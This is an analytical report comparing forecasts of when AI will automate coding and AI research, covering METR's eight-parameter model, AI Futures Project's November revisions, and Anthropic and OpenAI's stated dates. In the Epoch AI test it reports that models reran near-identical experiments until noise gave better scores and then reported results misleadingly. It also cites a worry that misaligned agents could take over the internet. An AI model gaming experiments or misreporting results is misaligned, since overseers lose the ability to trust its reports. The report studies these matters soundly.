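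The two groups were also in different situations, since Anthropic's staff can use new models before the public does, and METR's study came out in February, two months before the survey. Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all AI research labour. AI helps more with programming than with most other research work, so this suggests a figure somewhat above 1.7 for coding. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise among these sources.

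Future studies may have to do without a comparison group if few developers agree to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. The transcripts record what the AI did, so developers can keep using AI during the study. But someone still has to estimate how long a person would have needed, and the AI may have done work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

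### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He admired the larger model's detail but found it hard to understand and prone to overfitting, or matching quirks in the data that won't continue. He also worried about the parameter that controls whether the time-horizon trend curves upward, because changing it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle this parameter's value, so he left them out of his model.

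METR's model has three equations:

- Growth in algorithmic efficiency: S′ = R × S^(1−β)
- Research output: R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
- Share of research automated: f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, S′ is the rate at which it rises, and C is computing power. Effective compute is C × S. L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power add to research, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

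The term L ÷ (1 − f) is the core of the model. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that people wait only for each other. When AI has taken over half the tasks, people move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much labour. At 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. Research speeds up by much less because α is small. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.6 times as fast.

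The date can be roughly reproduced from Kwa's figures. Kwa put automation in January 2026 at between 25% and 50%. Going from the midpoint, 37.5%, to 99% raises the odds of automation (the automated share divided by the rest) from 0.6 to 99, a 165-fold increase. With a middle value of v, that requires about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031.

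The real pace varies because automation speeds up research, but improvements get harder to find and Kwa expects growth in labour and computing power to slow after 2029. He therefore ran the model repeatedly with inputs drawn from his ranges. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032 (his post gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035, most runs had research output 300 to 3,000 times as high.

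Kwa deliberately makes three assumptions that push the date later: AI never automates the last fraction of research, better performance on one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and the time-horizon trend doesn't curve upward. The date is also fairly robust, since 99% automation still arrives in 2034 if β is 0.9, close to the top of its range. Only a high β combined with slow automation pushes it past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

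That conclusion is a little strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its inputs are educated guesses, partly taken from other models of AI timelines, so its agreement with those models is not independent confirmation. Kwa also wanted to test it on earlier data but thought this was probably impossible because AI did very little of the research before 2025. The model's main advantage is that readers can see which guesses matter, namely how fast algorithms are improving and how much automation a given improvement brings.

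### The November forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic led AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts again in November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the underlying figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score. After October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

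Interviews with researchers suggest that AI helped by letting them test more ideas. One said he now tries more of the ideas that used to take a day or two just to code and run. Others give agents as many as ten ideas at once to build and test.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds 0.72, which gives the speedup of 1.7 that AI Futures Project uses. METR's central estimate is therefore a big surprise. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the fastest in the group, gave a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. But the lower end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, would imply a speedup from AI of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range and would have surprised hardly anyone.

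In November Lifland and colleagues used the new estimate, along with other data from Anthropic, to forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
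| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date needs the most caution. The forecasters got it by discarding every model run that did not match the new estimate. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, this left fewer than one run in 25, those with the most extreme inputs. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speedup had been rising more steeply than that in most of the remaining runs. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may also be wrong in some other way. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

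The other methods avoid this problem but mostly leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates earlier. Four of the five give 2027, and all of them rely to some extent on Anthropic data.

In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. He and all his co-authors now think it likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, so each of their medians falls in that year or earlier. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In April, when the forecasts were still for the automated coder, Lifland's median was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. A superhuman AI researcher must also be able to do all the coding, so Lifland's date for full coding automation has become at least two and a half years earlier in seven months.

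METR's two pieces of work are hard to reconcile. With middle values, Kwa's model implies that AI would be making research only about 1.2 times as fast in November 2026. Every researcher would have to become about 12 times as productive for extra labour alone to make research 1.7 times as fast. In April, Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold increase in productivity for coding. Labour may matter more than Kwa assumed, or AI may already be helping researchers choose better experiments, an effect his model leaves out.

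Alternatively, much of the acceleration may not come from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's finding that training computation doesn't explain the faster progress, but thinks the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments is a likely cause. If so, the speedup from AI is below 1.7 and the forecasts for 2027 are too early. Anthropic's redactions make this hard to check.

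Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to top-expert-dominating AI. Getting better at other kinds of work may require data from outside AI research, such as the results of slow or expensive real-world projects. METR's assessment has no bearing on how long that would take, so anyone who already expected this bottleneck before November has no reason to stop expecting it. The objection affects the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI much more than the one for the superhuman AI researcher.

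Other observers have changed their forecasts less than AI Futures Project has. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

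## Matching forecasts to the same milestone

Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher. Independent forecasters now seem to expect faster progress than the company does, but the two terms may not refer to equally capable systems. A proper comparison would match each forecast to a common list of milestones, then adjust for secrecy, the time between milestones and any assumptions about slowdowns.

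### Six milestones in order

1. Research intern: AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.
2. Automated coder: AI is worth more to a leading AI company than all its human software engineers.
3. Automated AI researcher: AI delivers larger research projects on its own.
4. Top-expert-dominating AI or powerful AI: AI matches or beats the best people at most or nearly all mental work.
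5. Wide deployment: employers use such AI for much of the work it could do.
6. Economic transformation: AI's effects are at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

The order of the first four milestones follows roughly from their definitions. An AI that can do all of AI research must be able to write the code, and one that beats experts at nearly everything can do AI research too. The last two are less strictly ordered, because weaker AI could be in wide use before milestone 4 is reached.

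The one new company claim in the table comes from Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. A question mark means the placement is doubtful.

| Milestone | Company claims | Model-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research intern | OpenAI: goal of September 2026, since reached by its own measurements | None |
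| 2. Automated coder | Amodei: AI may write essentially all code by March 2026 (?) | Uplift model with Kokotajlo's inputs: May 2028 |
| 3. Automated AI researcher | OpenAI: goal of March 2028 (?)<br>Clark: 60% by the end of 2028 (?) | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027<br>Kwa: 2032 (?)<br>Cotra's 2022 median: 2040 (?) |
| 4. Top-expert-dominating or powerful AI | Anthropic: late 2026 or early 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028<br>Direct Approach: 2029 (?)<br>Davidson: 2043<br>Cotra's 2020 median: 2052 (?) |
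| 5. Wide deployment | Amodei: disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs between 2027 and 2031 (?) | None with a fixed date |
| 6. Economic transformation | Amodei: much faster growth, possibly by 2031–2036 (?) | Jones and Tonetti's fastest version: growth near 10% by 2040 (?) |

OpenAI's automated AI researcher may be the weaker of the two systems in the opening comparison. The news site Ammon News quotes Altman describing it as "a legitimate AI researcher", which could mean one as good as an ordinary professional. A superhuman AI researcher would be worth more to a company than the world's best human research team. Clark's forecast is doubtful for a similar reason, since an AI could train its own successor without doing it as well or as cheaply as people would.

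Cotra's forecasts belong higher up the list than the term "transformative AI" suggests, because she models when AI will gain an ability, not when it will change the economy. In 2020 she required AI that could do almost any remote job, which is close to milestone 4. Her 2022 requirement was AI that could do most AI research, which is milestone 3. Some of the 12-year change in her median therefore comes from the change of milestone.

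Amodei's prediction about code probably belongs between the first two milestones. Redwood Research noted in 2025 that Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of only 20–40% even though AI was probably writing most of the code they committed. AI could write nearly every line and still need engineers to decide what to build and to fix its mistakes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents were speeding up research but still performed unevenly, which fits an intern better than an automated coder.

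The list omits some important dates. In the September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. The agents wouldn't need expertise in most fields to do this. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before wide deployment, so economic milestones may come too late to warn people planning safety measures.

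### What would count as powerful AI

Anthropic's description of powerful AI is hard to test as written. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post about the forecast, inferred three kinds of automation that such an AI should be capable of:

1. AI research: AI could do all or virtually all of it, and progress would be at least about as fast as with human researchers.
2. Other scientific research and development: AI could do virtually all the remote work at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
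3. White-collar work: AI could do the vast majority of jobs that people can do remotely.

The first forecast matches milestone 3, and the other two match milestone 4. None requires AI to take over every company at once. Because Amodei requires millions of fast copies of the AI, Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough computing power to do perhaps a quarter or more of America's remote white-collar work.

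Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the latest date that a charitable reading of "early 2027" allows. If AI could automate only AI research, the result would be unclear. He expects automation of AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, because the companies will automate their own research as soon as they can. Other employers may be slow to adopt AI or to give it the background knowledge it needs.

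Greenblatt's interpretation could be too demanding. If "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" refers to the ability of one brilliant person, powerful AI might do any single job but still need human help to run a whole research department. He considered this looser reading and rejected it because Amodei also describes powerful AI as a country of geniuses.

### Checkpoints for 2026

To avoid waiting until July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic should have expected to see during 2026. Anthropic had published no such forecasts apart from Amodei's predictions about code, so the checkpoints are Greenblatt's reconstruction. He based them on *AI 2027*, because he thought Anthropic expected a similar acceleration, and shortened the scenario to fit Anthropic's date:

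1. In the scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027.
2. In October 2025, Greenblatt judged that real progress was about four months behind, at the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario.
3. He interpreted Anthropic's forecast as March 2027, which left only 17 months.
4. 17 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.63, so each stage has to take about 60% as long as in the scenario.

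In the scenario, powerful AI arrives six months after full automation of coding. Shortening that gap to about three and a half months puts full automation of research engineering in December 2026. Greenblatt filled in the earlier dates by assuming that progress gradually speeds up, and adjusted some of the numbers by judgement.

| Checkpoint | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
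|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Engineers no longer needed | All or virtually all research engineering, much faster than people |

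AI would then automate all of AI research in February 2027 and become powerful AI in March.

The checkpoints are useful because Greenblatt and Anthropic should have expected different levels of progress well before the deadline. Greenblatt extrapolated from existing trends and expected December 2026 to look much like the March 2026 checkpoint.

Large software projects are poor milestones for comparing forecasts if the results are easy to check. In Greenblatt's timeline, AI also rewrites a whole compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) from scratch in October or November 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on such work is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while Greenblatt had expected about 4 times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon appears to be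 a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. An AI could therefore rewrite a compiler long before it could replace a company's engineers.

The shortened timeline also requires progress to speed up. Fitting 27 months of the scenario into 17 means moving at 1.6 times the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so it would have had to become about 2.4 times as fast. If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

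### Private and public arrival

Anthropic's forecast could come true without the public knowing, because it doesn't require a release. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are also defined by usefulness inside a company, so their dates can be compared with Anthropic's. A growth model instead depends on the date when customers can start using the AI.

Companies may also have better models than the ones tested publicly. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, the best of which had a time horizon of 27 hours. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figure to estimate the horizon on a company's own tasks. That gives less than two working days, far short of the September checkpoint. METR did look inside Anthropic, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

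Greenblatt doesn't expect powerful AI to stay secret for long. Companies would probably release it or something close to it, and if they didn't, credible evidence could still come out through greater transparency.

### How long each step takes

If two forecasts are for different milestones, a reader has to add or subtract the time between them. Published estimates of this lag vary widely:

| From | To | Lag | Basis |
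|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Powerful AI | 1 month | Greenblatt's reconstruction of Anthropic's view |
| Full automation of engineering | Powerful AI | 3.5 months | Greenblatt's reconstruction of Anthropic's view |
| Full automation of engineering | Powerful AI | Possibly 1–4 years | Greenblatt's own view |
| Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 1 year | Kokotajlo's medians at the start of 2026 |
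| Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2.5 years | Lifland's medians at the start of 2026 |

The last two are differences between medians, which only approximate the median lag, and they involve a lot of judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model's medians for the two milestones were about five and a half years apart. He reduced that to two and a half, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, one commenter gave an earlier date than Lifland for the automated coder but a later one for top-expert-dominating AI, so agreement on the first date doesn't imply agreement on the lag.

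The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues suggest a much shorter lag after the superhuman AI researcher arrives, with roughly even odds that both milestones arrive by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz also expects a short lag, because the automated researchers would immediately work on better AI. Tadepalli's point about data from outside AI research is a reason to expect a longer one.

Evidence about the lag between powerful AI and its economic effects is even weaker. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described what AI might achieve in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In September 2026 he gave a similar period for curing most major diseases, but counted from that date. The two statements are consistent if he thinks powerful AI is very close or now expects a shorter lag.

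### Forecasts that assume full speed

AI Futures Project has assumed full speed, meaning no deliberate slowdowns, in its forecasts only since August 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the group was unclear before then. Its documentation implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there wouldn't be any. This change could account for part of the difference between the group's older and newer dates, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

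Company leaders have begun to argue for going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause but proposes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. One would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown. OpenAI reaffirmed its March 2028 goal on the day Pachocki's essay came out, but cautioned that rapid self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

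The AI Futures Model gives a rough estimate of how much such measures would change the dates. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 if the rule stayed in place throughout takeoff. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days of delay, or slightly more if the model underestimates the effect, as he suspects.

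These delays are small compared with the uncertainty about lags, but a long pause would matter much more. To allow for one, a reader can combine two probabilities:

chance by a date = (chance at full speed × chance of no slowdown) + (chance with a slowdown × chance of a slowdown)

Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 if development continues at full speed, and a 20% chance to a pause that would prevent this. The unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 40%.

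### From OpenAI's goal to top-expert-dominating AI

OpenAI's March 2028 goal can be converted in four steps.

If OpenAI meets the goal exactly, the automated AI researcher will exist inside the company in March 2028. Top-expert-dominating AI would also count as having arrived when it first existed privately, so the dates need no adjustment for public release.

The second step is to choose a lag that suits the placement. If OpenAI's system can do all of AI research without people, the one-month lag from Greenblatt's reconstruction is the lower limit. If it is only a little better than an automated coder, Kokotajlo's lag of about one year is a moderate choice and Greenblatt's four-year lag is a cautious one. These three lags give April 2028, March 2029 and March 2032, respectively.

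Third, the calculation allows for a possible slowdown. Lifland thinks a waiting period would delay top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. About two of those months come before the superhuman AI researcher exists. The calculation fixes that researcher's arrival at March 2028, so only the remaining 1.5 to 3 months count. The table adds two months.

Fourth, the comparison should allow for OpenAI missing its goal. In the earlier example, where OpenAI has only a 25% chance of meeting it, the median date for the automated AI researcher is August 2031, which makes all the dates that depend on it 41 months later.

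| Top-expert-dominating AI arrives | 1-month lag | 1-year lag | 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its goal, full speed | April 2028 | March 2029 | March 2032 |
| OpenAI meets its goal, with a waiting period | June 2028 | May 2029 | May 2032 |
| Goal had a 25% chance, with a waiting period | November 2031 | October 2032 | October 2035 |

The range at full speed is therefore April 2028 to March 2032 if OpenAI meets its goal. The waiting period hardly changes this range, but allowing for doubts about the goal adds more than three years.

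Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is before the earliest date in the table. Their forecast is faster than OpenAI's goal implies, and the difference in milestones makes the gap larger. Kwa's model is much slower than both, with a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, even though that is an easier milestone than top-expert-dominating AI.

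## Finding the assumptions behind the gap

Even for roughly the same milestone, METR's model and OpenAI give dates about four years apart. Kwa's median for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, while OpenAI's goal for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. To find the source of the gap, a reader can change one input in the model to a value that favours the company's date, recalculate, and record how far the model's date moves. The reader then restores that input before changing the next.

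### Replacing one assumption at a time

METR's model is convenient for this because it has only eight parameters. In a simplified version, the number of years to 99% automation is the growth in effective compute still needed divided by the annual growth, both measured as logarithms. With Kwa's middle values and a start in January 2026, the result is autumn 2031. The table shows three replacements that favour OpenAI's forecast.

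| Input | Kwa's middle value | Replacement | Months saved, replacing it first | Months saved, replacing it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% of tasks | 17-fold | 4.5-fold | 32 | 23 |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 5-fold | 10-fold | 14 | 7 |
| Share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 37.5% | 50% | 7 | 3 |

Together, the replacements move the date to February 2028, a month before OpenAI's goal. No single replacement is enough, although easier automation alone gives the end of 2028, the date in Clark's forecast. None of the values is outlandish, since two are the most favourable ends of Kwa's own ranges and the tenfold gain is Epoch AI's best guess for algorithms and data combined. But meeting OpenAI's goal requires all of them at once, and Kwa's model would rarely produce that combination because it draws the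 inputs separately and assigns low probability to the ends of each range.

The order of replacement matters because the inputs interact. Faster algorithms shorten the remaining distance, so they save less time if easier automation has already shortened it. Taken separately, the three replacements save a total of 53 months, but together they save only 43. Reporting just one order gives too much credit to whichever assumption was replaced first.

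One solution is to report both columns, as the table does. Another is to average each input's saving over every possible order of changing the inputs. Eight inputs have 40,320 orders but only 256 combinations of old and new values, so this is quick with a small model. With a large model, it makes sense to first drop the inputs that hardly matter.

These dates are rough. The simplified calculation ignores both the speedup that automation gives to research and the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

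### The shape of the trend

Kwa found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. If every doubling takes the same amount, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If each takes less, the growth is superexponential (faster than exponential).

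The effect is easier to see with calendar time in place of effective compute:

total time = T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

T is the time the next doubling takes, n is the number of doublings needed, and d is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and starts from a horizon of 5 hours at 80% reliability in November 2026.

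| Each doubling, compared with the last | Automated coder needs a 1-year horizon | Automated coder needs a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% quicker | March 2028 | May 2028 |
| 10% quicker | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| Same length | June 2029 | July 2031 |
| 10% slower | September 2030 | March 2037 |

The required horizon makes a difference of two months in the top row and six and a half years in the bottom row. When d is below 1, the total cannot exceed T ÷ (1 − d), which is 36 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. A forecaster who is sure that doublings will keep getting quicker can therefore largely ignore the debate over what horizon the automated coder needs.

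A reasonable argument for quicker doublings is that an AI that can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one. But Redwood Research points out that full automation probably needs a long tail of skills that most tasks of moderate length don't require. Some of those skills could be particularly hard to train.

The measurements don't settle whether growth will keep accelerating. Doubling times were getting shorter up to 2025, as Greenblatt found, but *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year at the start of 2026, and it is still about tenfold. That looks more like a shift from one exponential to a faster one than continuing acceleration.

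More data won't quickly show whether growth is superexponential, either. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the next four would take 12.4 months instead of 14.4. A two-month difference is hard to detect when the confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned 3.6 doublings. Lifland and colleagues cited the disagreement about superexponential growth as one reason to want other ways to forecast the automated coder.

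### From faster engineers to faster progress

A company's date could also be right if AI speeds up research enough. In November 2025 Greenblatt estimated that AI progress might be only about 70% faster if engineers were effectively working ten times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, his estimate fixes the exponent e:

speed of AI progress = (speed of engineers)ᵉ

1.7 = 10ᵉ, so e = log₁₀ 1.7 ≈ 0.23

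The exponent is well below 1 because engineering is only part of research, experiments need computing power as well as people, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. With an exponent of 0.23, engineers who work twice as fast speed up progress by 17%, and they would have to work 20 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt gave one estimate rather than a formula, so the results are less reliable the further the engineering speedup is from tenfold.

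Anthropic's date requires engineering speed to have a much stronger effect on progress. In Greenblatt's reconstruction, progress has to be about 2.4 times as fast as at the start of 2026, and engineers are working about 5 times as fast by September. If faster engineering were the only cause, the exponent would have to be ln 2.4 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.54. With an exponent of 0.23, engineers would have to work about 45 times as fast to speed up progress by the same amount.

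Anyone who defends Anthropic's date has to believe that engineering matters more than twice as much as Greenblatt thinks, that engineers are getting a far larger speedup, or that AI also helps a lot with other parts of research, such as choosing experiments.

The order in which assumptions are tested also matters here. If engineers work twice as fast, raising the exponent from 0.23 to 0.54 increases the speed of progress from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal. If they work ten times as fast, the same change increases it from 1.7 to 3.5 times normal. Someone who tested the exponent first, using today's lower estimates of uplift, could wrongly conclude that it isn't important.

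In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect on the date, since both are growing quickly. It matters more for a date only a few months away, because computing power has little time to grow.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled:

1. Effective compute depends on both training computation and algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
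2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, maybe 10 times as much.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which is different from giving each one a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

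If a tenfold uplift doubles the rate of progress, the exponent is 0.30. Cotra's figure should be somewhat higher than Greenblatt's, because hers covers all research labour and Greenblatt's covers only engineering, and the two are close. Greenblatt's exponent also predicts that a tenfold speedup would make progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches what METR's central estimate implies for AI alone. The surprise in November may therefore have been about how much faster researchers were working, rather than how much that speed accelerated progress. An uplift of 12 would also remove most of the conflict between METR's assessment and Kwa's model.

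That depends on the staff reports being accurate, which there are good reasons to doubt. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier survey evidence in May and criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

The acceleration could also be smaller. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from about 2 times to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. If AI causes 80% of that 40% increase, it makes progress 1.32 times as fast, and an exponent of 0.23 would require an uplift of only 3.3, close to the 4 that staff reported in April. The same exponent fits a larger acceleration if the uplift is also larger, so researchers need to measure acceleration and uplift in the same company over the same months.

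Anthropic seems to think the feedback loop is already strong. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its share registration document that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must reach twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

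### Bottlenecks besides coding

Faster engineering speeds up research less if the research then has to wait for something else. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can do the rest of a research project.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). In each, they gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the outcome is what one would expect if research judgement lags behind coding.

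Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar test by Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

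Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with good ones.

Both original models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and then reported the results misleadingly. If a person has to check every result, the checking uses up some of the time AI saves.

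Neither test is strong evidence that AI can't speed up research. The agents had to work alone, while Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas themselves and give AI only the parts it does well. The tests are better evidence that no fully automated researcher exists yet, and the best models are improving. In experiments on training a small language model in fewer steps, Prime Intellect, an AI company, found no fundamentally new methods in any run, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models.

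Outside AI companies, more code has not led to a matching increase in finished software. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. As a power law, that gives an exponent of about 0.25 (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8). The similarity to Greenblatt's 0.23 may be a coincidence, since a release is not a research result. In both cases, though, most of the speedup at one stage does not carry through to later stages.

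Figures such as those in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* warrant caution. Anthropic reported that its engineers' quarterly output of code had grown roughly eightfold within a few years. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, replied that this makes the technology helpful, not "a great leap".

Computing power for experiments may be a more lasting limit. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called it the strongest objection to very fast progress, because large experiments can take weeks or months however many AI researchers are waiting for the results. He didn't consider the objection decisive, since a huge number of AI researchers might find ways around the limit. He said there was little historical evidence to go on, because there were few well-measured cases of a field receiving far more research labour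 while its other inputs stayed the same.

Davidson also answered the objection that improvements get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results let the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, they finish it in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. The feedback loop therefore slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last. In data on image classifiers, the effort slightly less than doubles each time, but this is too close to the threshold, and the data are too noisy, to favour either side.

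Long training runs are less of an obstacle if algorithms improve very fast. In Davidson's example, AI researchers improve algorithms by a factor of 10,000. A company can then train for one month instead of three and still gain a factor of about 3,300.

Data matters mostly for powerful AI, which has to do well in many fields besides AI research. Anthropic's date leaves about a month between the automation of AI research and powerful AI. In Greenblatt's reconstruction, that is possible because AI collects data faster and learns to need much less of it. Greenblatt doubts that data from the physical world is very important and guesses that Anthropic doubts it too, so assumptions about such data explain little of the gap between them. They explain more of the gap between Anthropic and Tadepalli, who expects some of the necessary data to come from slow real-world projects.

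According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### Arguments for above-trend progress

In November 2025, Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might exceed the trend by enough for Anthropic's forecast to come true, and found none of them convincing. Later events have weakened some of his counterarguments more than others.

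Of his arguments, his answer to the feedback loop has held up least well. He argued that AI could speed up engineering a great deal before overall progress changed much, so a large acceleration would come too late for Anthropic's date. METR's central estimate of 1.7 is well above the speedup he expected for 2026, but it is also well below the 2.4 that Anthropic's date requires, so he could still be right that the acceleration will come too late.

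Another argument was that in only 18 months AI had gone from barely able to do any software projects to fairly good at them. Its supporters distrusted time horizons and expected companies to train directly for longer tasks once AI was good at short ones. Greenblatt had some sympathy for this and gave a 15% chance that AI would speed up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026. If the informal reports of a 12-fold uplift are accurate, that has now happened.

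His underestimate of AI's ability on large, easily checked software tasks also led him to expect faster progress in 2026, according to Redwood Research.

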